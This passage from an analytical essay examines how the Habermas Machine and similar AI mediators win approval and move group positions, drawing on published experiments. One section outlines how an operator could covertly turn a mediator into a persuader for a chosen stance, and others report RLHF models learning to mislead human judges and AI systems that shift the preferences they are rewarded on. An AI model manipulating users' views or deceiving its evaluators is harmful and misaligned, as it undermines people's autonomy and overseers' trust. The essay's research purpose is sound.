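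A mediator can't use that advantage, because it has one short text to represent five people and most of the words have to describe what they think. But short texts can still persuade. The slowed-down AI wrote only about 350 words in a typical conversation and was as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved people by 9.7 points.

In the 2026 experiments, people rated the AI above the canvassers on every item the researchers asked about, including empathy. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect "a general sense of having been convinced". If being convinced makes people rate a conversation partner as more empathetic, it could easily make them rate a statement as more agreeable.

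Five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Mediation participants rate statements within minutes of reading them, when any persuasive effect is at or near its peak. An endorsement score therefore fully counts changes of mind that may mostly wear off. Asking for the ratings again a few months later would show how much of the approval lasts, and would be easy to add to any future experiment.

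### Turning a mediator into a persuader

Christopher Summerfield worked on the mediators and the 2025 persuasion study, and is also an author of the 2026 one. This overlap helps explain why the designs are so similar, but it isn't evidence that the mediator has a hidden purpose. Because the designs are so similar, it is fairly easy to list what an operator would have to change to turn one into the other.

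The operator would first need to choose a stance, such as support for lower taxes, and write it into the writing model's prompt, the selection rule or both. The reward model would need a different label, so the operator would have to ask people for their position before and after each statement and train the model to predict movement towards the stance. The operator would also have to drop the voting rule, or at least replace it with an average of predicted movement, because an election among predicted preferences protects members who don't want to move. The candidates, the ranking step and the interface could stay the same.

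With less effort, an operator could keep the trained reward model and add a bonus for drafts that favor the operator's stance, choosing among those the group would probably accept anyway. This would be weaker than a purpose-built persuader because it doesn't predict who will change their mind. It would also be harder to notice, because the group would still get statements it liked. In both cases the operator has to add the stance deliberately, whereas undirected persuasion only requires that the two conditions in the worked example hold.

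### How much one pick in sixteen can do

Selection can make a particular text at most 16 times as likely to win with 16 drafts as it is to be written in a single attempt, because a text has to appear among the drafts to be picked. If the writing model produces a certain highly manipulative statement once in 10,000 attempts, the group will see it at most once in 625 picks, however highly the reward model scores it.

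Information theorists measure this sort of shift in *bits*, where each bit stands for a doubling. Sixteen is four doublings, so one pick from 16 shifts the distribution of the model's output by at most 4 bits. The average shift is smaller. For $n$ drafts without ties it comes to

$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-1}{n}\log_2 e$$

which is about 2.6 bits when $n$ is 16. The full procedure involves more than one pick. Reducing 64 drafts to one winner allows up to 6 bits, 2 of which come from the participants' own vote, and the revision round then repeats the exercise. In the persuasion experiments, choosing from 12 replies allowed about 3.6 bits per turn, or roughly 25 over a conversation of seven turns. All that selection, with a label that measured persuasion directly, bought at most a few percentage points. A mediator picks less often and uses a label that reflects persuasion only in part, so the effect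 of its selection is probably smaller still.

If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 drafts will on average score about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting that draft raises the expected persuasive pull, or how far the draft moves people, by roughly $1.77 \times \rho \times \sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of pull among the drafts and $\rho$ is the correlation between pull and score. If $\sigma$ is one point and $\rho$ is 0.3, selection adds about half a point. Both values are guesses, as no one has published either number for a mediator.

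Bits measure how unusual the selected text can be, but they don't measure how much the choice matters. Choosing between a draft that supports lower taxes and one that opposes them takes only one bit if the model writes both equally often. The limit applies only to selection. Fine-tuning changes the model, so a kind of text that was rare before training can become common afterwards, and each round builds on the last. The Habermas Machine's fine-tuning on quality ratings leaves less room for persuasion than fine-tuning on endorsement would, but it still leaves some if people give higher quality ratings to texts that have just convinced them.

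### Preferences that the system can change

The worked example is a small case of a general problem, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. An AI system can alter the preferences it is meant to satisfy. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and would score it at −100, but once the material has made him a believer, he would score it at +100. Whether the system should show it depends on whether we use Bob's score from before or after he changes, and we can't settle that choice mathematically.

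Carroll and colleagues call such a situation *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no course of action is best under every set of preferences the person might come to have. The vote between statements A and C is normatively ambiguous because the group prefers A by 2 to 1 before reading and C by 2 to 1 afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count. Under *final reward*, the person as they are at the end judges everything that happened. This lets the system raise its score by changing the person, though the objective sounds sensible because people often see things more clearly in hindsight. Manipulating Bob is the best policy under final reward even if the system acts only once and never sees him again. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary training on human approval to this objective, since people judge a model's output after they have seen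 it. Endorsement ratings work the same way.

The obvious repair is to use *initial reward*, which judges everything by the preferences the person started with. In the worked example this removes the movement term, so A and B score 80 each and C no longer wins, with 75. A mediator could approximate it by having one set of people write opinions and asking others with similar views, who have read nothing, where they stand on each proposal. But initial reward can lock people into their first opinions. If a dog-lover learns about his neighbours' allergies and changes his mind for that good reason, the mediator gets no reward. A system that serves only someone's original wishes may even make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it.

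Another common suggestion is to make systems short-sighted, so that they can't plan to change people now and be rewarded for it later. The Habermas Machine's selection step is already short-sighted, because it picks the drafts it predicts people will rank highest in the coming vote and ignores how they will react to a later revision. This rules out influence that takes several steps to work, such as writing a mild first statement to make people more receptive to the second, but it doesn't prevent a single text from persuading its readers and being rated highly as a result.

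Each of the eight options either rewards some influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that inaction is often the only acceptable choice. The most cautious option accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could end up with. A version for mediators might require a statement to beat its rivals when judged by members' original views and also by their later ones. C would fail this test against A, and so might a statement that members had all come to prefer for good reasons.

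These results are about systems that optimize perfectly. A small reward model choosing among 16 drafts optimizes far less well, so a theoretical incentive may have no visible effect. The theory explains why maximizing endorsement can reward changing people's minds, but experiments are needed to measure how much it does so in practice.

### Approval for wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an experiment in which approval training went wrong in a related way. Researchers tested *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the standard method of adjusting a language model towards outputs that people approve of. They used tasks with right and wrong answers so that they could compare approval with correctness. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on question answering, depending on the reward used in training,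 and by 14.3 points on programming.

The error rate of the people judging the answers rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent on question answering with the task-specific reward, and from 31.3 to 45.7 percent on programming. They accepted more wrong answers as correct, though nobody had asked the model to mislead them. After the researchers trained the model on a better reward, it misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that the fault lay in the reward rather than the method.

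The result concerns models from 2024, and reinforcement learning changes a model much more than picking one output in 16 does. But later evidence suggests that the human weakness behind the result persists. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Approval and persuasion scores that people give right after reading will therefore do little to penalize false claims.

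Most questions put to mediators, such as what the voting age should be, have no correct answer, but the statements still contain factual claims. In one example from Bakker and colleagues, three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. One wanted lower limits, arguing that fast driving increases pollution and wastes fuel. The other two were broadly happy with the current limits, and neither mentioned pollution or fuel. The machine wrote that current limits were appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter, and that people needed more education about how driving too fast affects fuel efficiency and pollution. The statement thus presented one person's claim as something the whole group wanted the public to learn. The claim is broadly true, but Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that even the later system can't check facts, so if it had been false, someone in the group would have had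 to notice.

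## How a statement can win approval without changing anyone's mind

People often endorse a group statement while reporting that their own view hasn't changed. In their 2024 experiments, Tessler and colleagues asked participants about both after each discussion. Participants reported no change of view in 60.3 percent of cases, and in 66.6 percent they chose the final group statement over their own written opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. Because these shares total well over 100 percent, the same person must have given both answers in at least roughly a quarter of cases. Some of these people may have changed their views without noticing. But there are several other reasons to approve of a text, and the experiments test some of them fairly well and others hardly at all.

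### Fit to the group

In the best test of fit, Bakker and colleagues silently gave the system only three or four of a group's five opinions for some statements. Members whose opinions were included agreed with the statement more than those whose opinions were left out, by an average of 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). They rated its quality only 0.10 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

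An argument that worked on everyone would have left almost no gap between the two sets of members. Good writing can't explain the gap either, since both sets liked the writing about equally.

The test measures the difference in approval between two sets of readers, so it can't show how much of the approval they had in common came from persuasion. It probably also understates fit, because in a group of five, an excluded member's opinion will often resemble one that was included. And a text might persuade people better when it uses their own reasons, in which case part of the difference would be due to persuasion. That part is probably small, judging by the chatbot experiments, in which personal information about the listener barely increased the chatbots' effect.

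The layout of the rating page may also have affected the ratings. Participants saw the statement directly beneath the opinion they had written, which invited them to compare the two. They may have given more weight to how well the two matched than they would have if they had read the statement on its own a week later.

A statement can fit a group without combining its members' views. In a published example about whether the government should subsidize house prices, the system copied one participant's opinion almost word for word, including "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle". Three of the five members favoured subsidies and a fourth was open to them if the budget allowed, so the copied opinion already suited most of the group.

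But copying can't be the usual explanation. In another evaluation, participants rated three machine statements alongside the opinions of the three other people in their group. The machine's statements had a higher average rating 78 percent of the time, and the best statement was rated above the best opinion 65 percent of the time. This comparison is a little unfair to the humans, who wrote their opinions to express themselves, not to please the other three.

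### Compromise

To measure compromise, Tessler and colleagues used *text embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers (768 of them in this case) that a language model assigns to a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The numbers work like coordinates on a map. For each question, the team embedded a sentence in favour, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and a sentence against, and drew a straight line through the two points. They then found the place on the line closest to each opinion and each group statement. On a scale where the sentence against is at 0 and the sentence in favour is at 1, that place is

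$$p(t) = \frac{(t - n)\cdot(a - n)}{\lVert a - n \rVert^2}$$

where $t$ is the embedding of the text, $a$ that of the sentence in favour and $n$ that of the sentence against. If a group's opinions lie between 0.3 and 0.7, a statement at 0.5 is within their range and one at 0.8 is outside it. By this measure, 96 percent of the group statements fell within the range of their own group's opinions.

So the machine's statements were seldom more extreme than the views of everyone in the group. This is limited evidence of compromise, because a word-for-word copy of any member's opinion would also fall within the group's range, as the statement about house prices presumably would. The scores are also rough, because those for the written opinions correlated at 0.64 with the positions participants gave on the rating scale, so the two share about 41 percent of their variation.

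A single line also can't represent a new idea. In the session on compulsory voting, the machine suggested encouraging turnout by other means, which doesn't fall between fining non-voters and leaving them alone. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves this kind of new synthesis. The *Habermas Machine* explainer calls the analysis "pretty ad hoc".

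A middle position does not guarantee approval either. In another of Bakker and colleagues' examples, four people discussed whether to ban smoking in the home, and only one of them wanted a ban. The full system proposed banning smoking in public places but not at home. Two members strongly agreed, one somewhat agreed, and the supporter of a home ban somewhat disagreed. A version without the reward model proposed a ban in homes with children, which sounds much more like a compromise. One person agreed, two were neutral, and the supporter of a home ban liked it even less than the statement that rejected one. This is only one example, but in it the majority's view won more approval than the compromise.

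### Revision

Groups usually prefer the revised statement to the first one. In Tessler and colleagues' three main sets of sessions, the revised version won between 64 and 68 percent of the final comparisons. But participants had already worked on critiques by then, so their preference may partly reflect *effort justification*, the tendency to value things more after working for them.

To rule out effort as the explanation, the team ran a further experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, so they had put in the same effort whichever statement they were judging. They then ranked new machine-written statements, some generated with the critiques and some without. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, even after the team controlled for length.

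The content of the critiques therefore helped, and the simplest explanation is that the revised statements better fit what people wanted. Suppose Marta complains that the draft about dogs has no rule for the lift. The machine adds one, and she raises her rating by a point but remains just as opposed to dogs. But a revision might also persuade people by answering an objection with a good argument, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Leaving out one member's critique, as Bakker and colleagues left out opinions, would at least show whether the gain comes mainly from people whose complaints the machine addressed.

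People may also approve of a text because they feel they helped shape it. Tessler and colleagues' follow-up reports that in surveys after the sessions, participants felt most of the time that they had affected the outcome. Someone whose complaint is answered in the new version has good reason to feel this, and the feeling may account for part of the approval that the critiques added. In some sessions, though, the revisions were small. The *Habermas Machine* explainer notes that on compulsory voting, the revised statements changed only minor details of the first winning statement.

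### Length and polish

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one person in each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay by writing statements that the group preferred. In each round, the other members saw one statement from their mediator and one from the machine, with no critiques or revision. The machine's 56 to 44 lead comes from these comparisons. The odds of a higher rating from participants were also 36 percent greater for the machine's statements on endorsement and 54 percent greater on quality.

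The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, even though the team had spent several pilot tests trying to get people to write longer ones. Length affected the rankings, the quality ratings and endorsement, and the only advantage the team reports as remaining after controlling for length is in endorsement. The well-known 56 to 44 result may therefore be partly due to length, while participants' personal agreement with the statements seems to depend on more than that.

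Polish probably played a part. A separate set of 155 people, who judged the statements from outside the groups, found the machine's clearer and more informative, less illogical and better at capturing the majority's view. They were also less likely to think that the writer had slipped in a personal opinion. The machine can't have won these judges over by fitting the text to them, because it never had their opinions. But they saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. (The article's opening summary lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages with outside judges, which presumably refers to the item about the writer's personal opinion.)

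In 2022, the full system had likewise received more "excellent quality" ratings than the version without a reward model, and Bakker and colleagues concede that they "do not know exactly why the statements are preferred". The reward model predicted people's choices better than a rule that always picked the longer statement, so length alone doesn't explain them. It also did better than several measures of how much wording a statement shared with the person's opinion, so people weren't just looking for their own phrases. Good writing may raise everyone's rating by a similar amount, which would fit the quality ratings in the exclusion test.

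### Vagueness

A writer can also win approval by leaving out whatever people would object to. The speed-limit example from 2022 partly shows this. Only one of the three participants wanted lower limits in general, but another wanted some of the already low limits, such as 30 miles per hour in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced, and the third liked the reduced limits near schools and parks. So all three had some sympathy for lower limits in busy places.

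None of that is in the machine's statement, which calls the current limits appropriate. The statement still includes the wish for better enforcement and the mention of schools. It mentions fuel and pollution only as a topic for education, and it leaves out road deaths, another reason one participant gave for lower limits. Everybody can recognize something in the text without having to accept a lower limit anywhere. The text also doesn't specify how strict the enforcement should be.

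A statement may win approval because it is vague. The scoring rubric in *Agora* (2026), a system for teaching people to find consensus with the help of AI personas, gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of an ambiguous statement, which may have high support but low quality. In a follow-up to their own earlier work, Tessler and colleagues worry that optimizing for endorsement in large groups might lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

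Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested the assumption on the Habermas Machine's own statements. (Bakker is one of the authors.) They treat a text as ambiguous if people disagree about what it implies in particular cases. For the question of whether to reduce the prison population, one case was a proposal to replace most prison sentences under 12 months with community orders. Raters judge whether the case fits the statement. If $\bar{x}$ is the average of their answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the ambiguity for that case is

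$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1 - \bar{x})$$

The disagreement score for a case is 0 when all the raters agree, 0.36 when they split 90 to 10, and 1 when they split evenly. The statement's score is the average over all the cases. "The building should be considerate about pets" would score high, because half of Marta's neighbours might think it allows a Great Dane on the third floor and half might think it doesn't. A rule with a weight limit would score close to 0.

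The statements came from a virtual citizens' assembly, in which Tessler and colleagues asked groups from a representative sample of UK residents the same set of questions. Dong and colleagues scored 612 winning statements for ambiguity. For each question, they had language models play 30 different stakeholders and judge 60 cases. In the 203 discussions that began with members on both sides, fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements. Neutral ratings and weak agreement rose by about as much as strong agreement fell, and disagreement changed little. Vagueness seems to have reduced enthusiasm for the statements without winning over opponents, although Dong and colleagues had predicted that it would help.

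They found much the same on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on each other's short statements. In four public consultations, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, vaguer statements did not reliably win more support from both main opinion groups, and they may have done worse in the consultation about energy.

These results make the usual assumption doubtful, but they don't refute it. In the one check against human raters, on 20 rules about campus speech, the simulated raters' scores correlated at only 0.48 with people's. One of the stakeholders simulated for the UK prison question was a homeowner in Michigan. Dong and colleagues also didn't control for length, and a longer statement may be both more specific and better liked. All 612 statements had already come first in their groups' rankings, so the comparison leaves out any specific drafts that lost because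 somebody objected to a detail. Those drafts would show whether vagueness helps a statement win approval.

The groups were also small, so the worry about large ones remains. Suppose each detail puts off one person in ten. The chance that nobody objects to it is 59 percent in a group of five, but about half a percent in a group of 50. A system that picks whatever the least satisfied member likes best, like the Rawlsian version from 2022, would have to drop nearly every detail in the large group. The Schulze method can keep a detail if more people want it than mind it. Whether large groups get bland text may therefore depend a good deal on the rule for choosing the winner.

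### Accepting without believing

Tessler and colleagues borrow the linguistic notion of common ground, which comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. He distinguishes accepting a proposition from believing it. To accept something is to treat it as true for some purpose, as a scientist might accept a simplified model to do a calculation. A proposition is common ground when everyone in the group accepts it, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. Marta can accept that the building will try out dogs for six months, and help write the rule about barking, while still believing that the trial is a mistake.

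In their 2024 article, Tessler and colleagues suggest that participants may endorse a statement because they see it as the outcome of a fair process, even if it doesn't entirely match their own view. The statement might express "settled disagreement", where people still differ but recognize the state of their disagreement. The follow-up adds "meta-consensus", where people accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair.

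Approval without a change of mind is easiest to explain when the statement itself describes the disagreement. If the text is "Most of us would welcome dogs, but some of us would not", Marta can give it a 7 because she believes it's true of her neighbours, without expressing a view on whether to allow dogs.

This explanation has much less evidence behind it than fit does. Participants had to say whether they *personally* agreed with a statement, which should have discouraged them from approving it merely as a fair record. Many statements also spoke for the whole group in the form "We believe", which is awkward to endorse for someone who doesn't. Outside judges found the machine's summaries no fairer than the human mediators', which is evidence against this explanation for the machine's lead over them. Researchers could test the explanation by asking participants both whether they agree with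 each statement and whether it describes the group accurately. They would also need to ask what each member thinks the others accept, because a private rating covers only the first part of Stalnaker's definition.

The distinction matters when somebody acts on the result. Bakker and colleagues warn that people could present a consensus statement as unanimous, or use it to justify something they otherwise couldn't. If Marta gives a 7 to an accurate description of her neighbours, her landlord would be wrong to count that rating as support for allowing dogs.

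## How far participants' own positions moved

Some people did change their own positions during the Habermas Machine sessions. In the 2024 experiments, Tessler and colleagues used participants' position ratings from before the first discussion and after the last one to calculate *group agreement*, the difference between the shares of a group on the two sides of the proposition. If $a$ of the $n$ members agree and $d$ disagree, it is

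$$G = 100 \times \frac{|a - d|}{n}$$

A group of five scores 20 if it splits 3 to 2, 60 if it splits 4 to 1, and 100 if it is unanimous. Undecided members count only towards $n$, so four supporters and one undecided person score 80.

In the three main sets of sessions, group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points, or about 8 on average. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent, and the other two showed similar shifts. Agreement also rose significantly in the virtual citizens' assembly, whose 200 participants were representative of the UK population.

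### Eight points in a group of five

In a group of five, one person who crosses from the minority to the majority increases the majority's lead by 40 percentage points. If five such groups each discuss one question and only one of the 25 people crosses over, the average increase is eight points. Two undecided people joining the larger side would have the same effect.

That result is consistent with the rise in unanimous groups, even though the first looks small and the second looks large. In the first set of sessions, about 16 more discussions in every 100 were unanimous at the end than at the start. If one holdout switched sides in each of those, that alone would add 6.3 points to the average, which is most of the 8.6-point increase.

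Some movement also doesn't show up in the average. About 23 percent of groups were unanimous from the start and couldn't rise, so the rest must have risen by at least 10 points on average. The figure is also net, so a person who leaves a majority cancels out a person who joins one. Movement within one side doesn't count. On a seven-point scale, someone who goes from 1 to 3 has softened a good deal but still disagrees, while someone who moves just as far from 3 to 5 goes from mild disagreement to mild agreement and adds the full 40 points if the majority agrees.

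A rating can also change because the person now understands the proposition differently. One of Marta's neighbours might give "The building should allow dogs" a 3 because he imagines dogs in every flat right away. After reading about a six-month trial with a rule about barking, he takes "allow" to include a trial and gives the same sentence a 5. He might have supported a trial all along if anyone had suggested it. Keeping the wording fixed prevents false movement caused by people rating a different text, but they can still interpret the same text differently.

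### What people reported about themselves

In the surveys after each question, participants reported no change of view in 60.3 percent of cases. In 30.1 percent they said their view had moved "closer to the group opinion", and in 4.6 percent they said it had moved in some other way.

Published descriptions of these numbers vary in strength. The abstract of the 2024 article says that discussants "often updated their views", where "often" must mean about a third of the time. The *Habermas Machine* explainer makes a stronger claim, that AI mediation "does cause people to change their mind", and adds as evidence that people admit to it. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues write only that "some amount of belief change occurred", which is closer to what the data can support.

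People can move towards the group without changing sides, which may be why 30 percent reported moving but the net change was only one person in 25. A participant who went from strong to moderate disagreement could truthfully report having moved closer to the group, as could a member of the majority who became less sure. Some of the 30 percent may also have said they moved closer out of politeness, because the survey came at the end of an exercise in finding common ground.

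Many people who reported no change also preferred the group statement to their own opinion as an expression of what they now thought, which is harder to explain. Overall, participants preferred the group statement in 66.6 percent of cases.

The simplest explanation is that the two questions are about different things. People asked whether their view has changed will probably think about which side they are on, while people choosing between two paragraphs also have to consider the reasons, conditions and wording. A participant who still opposes compulsory voting might prefer a statement that opposes it and also suggests other ways of raising turnout. It isn't obvious whether accepting those suggestions counts as changing her mind. Participants also had only five minutes to write their opinions, and their paragraphs averaged just 65 words, so it was easy for a longer text written afterwards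 to improve on them.

Other explanations are less favorable to the process. Participants had already ranked the statements and made a final choice between two of them, so they may have picked the group statement partly to be consistent. Or they may have moved without noticing, since people are not very good at remembering what they used to think. The team has released the position ratings and surveys, so researchers could check whether the people who reported no change gave the same rating before and after. If their ratings had drifted towards the group, the 60.3 percent would overstate how many people kept their original position.

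### Conformity or reconsideration

Suppose Marta rates the dog proposition 2, a second resident rates it 4 and a dog-lover rates it 6, and the group's ratings afterwards are 3, 4 and 5. Marta may have gone up by one and the dog-lover down by one. Or Marta may have gone up to 5 after learning that the dogs would be trained, while the dog-lover dropped to 3 after reading about the allergies. Both cases produce the same set of final ratings. Group agreement is zero before and after in both, so it would not detect any of this movement.

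*Beyond Polarization (2026)* distinguishes shifts that preserve the order of participants' opinions from shifts that change it. If everyone moves towards the average by the same proportion, the order stays the same, and the pattern is consistent with conformity or with *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme answers to be followed by milder ones. If people swap places, this suggests that they have reconsidered the question. Comparing the spread of opinion before and after isn't enough to tell these patterns apart, but each participant's ratings help.

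Tessler and colleagues found in individual ratings that participants' starting positions, and those of the others in their group, helped to predict where they ended up. People seem to have moved part of the way towards each other rather than swapped positions. This doesn't show that they were merely conforming, because one good counterargument may also move someone a modest distance.

The others' starting positions had more influence on participants who strongly endorsed the final statement, but this correlation doesn't show that the statement changed their positions. Some people may be more agreeable than others, and an agreeable person would both rate the statement highly and drift towards the group, even if the statement had no effect.

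### Reading opinions without a group statement

People who spend an hour thinking about politics and reading strangers' opinions might converge even without a mediator. To test this, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 372 people in 75 groups. These participants wrote opinions as usual, but then rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. Their group agreement fell by half a point, with a standard error of about one point. That is indistinguishable from no change, and the team would have been very unlikely to miss a rise of eight points.

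This control rules out several mundane explanations for the convergence. Its participants also wrote down their views, saw that others disagreed and answered the same kind of question twice. If writing an opinion or filling in a scale a second time were enough to produce convergence, this group should have converged too. The difference between this cohort and the main ones was also statistically significant, and comparing them directly is a better test than noting that one group changed and the other didn't.

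But the control differed from the full procedure in several ways. It had no group statement and no critique phase, so participants didn't write a response to the group's position, read a revised version or choose between the two. They also saw no text implying that agreement was the goal, and they presumably spent less time on each question. The team recruited them as a separate cohort, so they may have differed from the other participants. The comparison shows that the whole procedure brings groups together more than reading and rating other people's paragraphs does. It can't show whether choosing statements for predicted endorsement contributed, because the control had no statements to choose from.

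The control condition may also be a weak baseline. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that taking part in deliberation probably matters more than being exposed to other people's, and that on highly polarized issues mere exposure may have little effect or even backfire. If so, we should have expected the control group's result, and almost any more active procedure might have beaten it.

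Unlike separate opinions, a group statement also shows where the group ended up, which can matter by itself. *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference* reports five studies in which researchers told people how such a conference had changed the opinions of the citizens who took part, but gave no new information about the merits of the policies. People's opinions still shifted on several of the policies. A statement that begins "We believe" could have a similar effect on someone who skims the arguments. The control group could have worked out the majority view from the opinions they were shown, but nobody announced it to them as an outcome.

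### When the human mediator won

In the experiment with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues did an exploratory analysis of the rounds in which the group preferred the human's statement to the machine's. They found convergence similar to that in the main sessions, and suggest that it may come from the process of caucus mediation and not from anything specific to the AI.

These sessions also had no critique phase. If the finding holds up, people can converge without writing critiques or reading revisions, which would make the group statement the most likely explanation for the difference between the main sessions and the control. It would also mean that convergence doesn't require a reward model or 16 drafts.

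The results from rounds that the human won call for caution for two reasons. Participants had also read the machine's losing statement, so either text could have moved them. The analysis also covers only rounds in which members liked what the person had written, and groups that were already close to agreement may have been easier to write for.

The human mediators could earn a bonus, so they were also trying to maximize endorsement, using their own judgment in place of a reward model. They were therefore not a control for optimization. If writing for approval tends to change minds, we would expect it to do so whether a person or a model writes the statement.

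### Groups that talked to each other

Groups can also converge without a mediator or a group statement. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Everyone read a neutral briefing on one policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked to an AI chatbot that asked about their reasoning and was instructed not to persuade them. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed the policy for ten minutes in a text chat with no AI present.

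In all three conditions, the discussion narrowed the gap between the two most extreme members of the group. On a seven-point scale, the gap shrank by an average of 0.56 points when people had first reflected with the chatbot, 0.45 when they had written alone and 0.37 when they had watched the video. A reduction of 0.37 is what we would see if one of the two most extreme members moved one point towards the other in 37 of every 100 groups, and the gap stayed the same in the rest. Li and colleagues suggest that reflecting with the chatbot prepares people to converge further. The order of the three averages fits that idea, but they report only whether each reduction differed from zero, not whether the reductions differed from one another.

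The *Habermas Machine* explainer says that convergence "does not happen without mediation". This is correct for the opinion-exposure control but wrong as a general claim. People in a chat can converge without a mediator, probably because they can ask what someone meant, concede a point or propose a compromise, while people in the control could only rate what others had written.

The result doesn't show that talking works as well as the Habermas Machine, because group agreement and the gap between extremes are different measures, and the topics, countries and group sizes also differed. All three conditions included a discussion, so we can't tell from the experiment how far the gap would have narrowed if people had just answered the question again.

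Regression to the mean could also have contributed to the narrowing, though the study's design should remove most of this effect. The researchers put at least one supporter and one opponent in each group when possible, as they did in 303 of the 391. People selected for their opposing views tend to look slightly less opposed when asked again. But the researchers formed the groups using the first rating and measured the narrowing from a second one.

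The video condition also indicates how unstable such ratings are. After seven minutes of irrelevant video, 17.4 percent of people changed the rating they had given shortly before, and 6.4 percent moved between supporting, opposing and being neutral. So one person's changed answer is poor evidence that anything persuaded them. The rise in group agreement in 2024 is better evidence, since random changes would also have affected the opinion-exposure cohort, where agreement did not rise.

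Over the whole experiment, people's ratings moved by almost the same amount in each condition (0.73 points with the chatbot, 0.76 with solitary writing and 0.79 with the video). Chatbot users changed more before the discussion, while people who had watched the video changed more during it. A researcher who stopped measuring before the discussion would have credited the chatbot with changes that, on average, happened in the other groups a few minutes later. Similarly, if a group is going to meet and talk anyway, some of the convergence that follows a mediator's group statement might have happened in the meeting without it.

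Adding an AI facilitator to a group discussion seems to do little to increase agreement. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three divide real money among charities. Each member privately proposed a division before and after a five-minute group chat. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, every group held one discussion with no facilitator, one with an AI that summarized, and one with an AI that asked questions and stepped in when the group seemed to agree too quickly. Neither AI significantly increased consensus, although the differences favoured the AIs.

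The typical group scored 91 out of 100 for consensus after talking in the first round, which left little room for improvement. Parisi and colleagues had also told participants that groups in closer agreement would have more influence over where the money went, so the final proposals may reflect a desire for influence as well as sincere opinions about the charities. Participants still clearly preferred the discussions with an AI, but people can like a process better without agreeing more at the end of it, so a mediator's popularity is not evidence that it changes people's positions.

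| What group members did | Could they reply to each other? | Critique and revision? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked machine-written group statements (main Habermas Machine sessions) | Only through critiques sent to the machine | Yes | Group agreement rose by about 8 points |
| Rated each other's opinions | No | No | No change |
| Compared a human's statement with the machine's and preferred the human's | No | No | Convergence similar to the main sessions |
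| Chatted for ten minutes after an unrelated video (Li and colleagues) | Yes | No | Gap between extremes narrowed by 0.37 scale points |
| Chatted for five minutes, with or without an AI facilitator (Parisi and colleagues) | Yes | No | High consensus, with no significant gain from the AI |

### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these experiments varied how strongly a system selected for endorsement and then compared how far people's positions moved. The main Habermas Machine sessions come closest, because Tessler and colleagues also used them to test versions of the system with parts removed. The eight-point average may therefore include discussions in which people read statements from weaker versions. The team used those versions to explain endorsement and reported convergence only for whole sets of sessions. The released ratings might allow a rough comparison between discussions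 won by weaker and stronger versions. But the groups picked the winners themselves, so this comparison would have the same problem as the one based on rounds that the human mediators won.

An easy test would be to give some groups the top-scoring draft and others a random one, since the machine already generates 16 drafts. If both sets of groups converged equally, reading any competent summary might be enough to bring people's positions closer.

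The team also hasn't reported what happens when a group gets a statement written for a different group. The virtual citizens' assembly would have been ideal for testing this, since every group discussed the same nine questions and the machine had written dozens of statements about each. If another group's statement on the minimum wage moved people as far as their own group's did, the arguments would probably be responsible, and fitting the statement to each member's opinion would matter for approval but not for persuasion. If it moved them less, it could be because the statement left out their concerns or because they didn't care what the other group thought. Telling some readers truthfully whose statement it was, and giving others no source, would help separate these two explanations. A third set of groups could read only the numbers, such as "four of you agree and one disagrees", to show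 how much people move just from learning where the others stand.

The existing data also can't show whether the changes last. Participants gave their final ratings at the end of the session, about half an hour after finishing the first question and within minutes of finishing the third. The chatbots in the persuasion experiments lost most of their effect over several months, and changes made after reading a short statement could fade at least as fast. The citizens' assembly met weekly for three weeks, so the team could have repeated the first week's questions in the third, but the article reports no follow-up of this kind. If the released data record the order of the questions, researchers could at least check whether positions moved less on the first question than on the third.

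For anyone thinking of using a mediator, the most important comparison is with ordinary conversation. Testing this would require randomly assigning people from one pool to either the Habermas Machine or a group chat of the same length, with the same questions and the same ratings before and after. The evidence so far comes from separate experiments, and most of the evidence on the Habermas Machine comes from the people who built it.

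## Which way positions moved, and who could steer them

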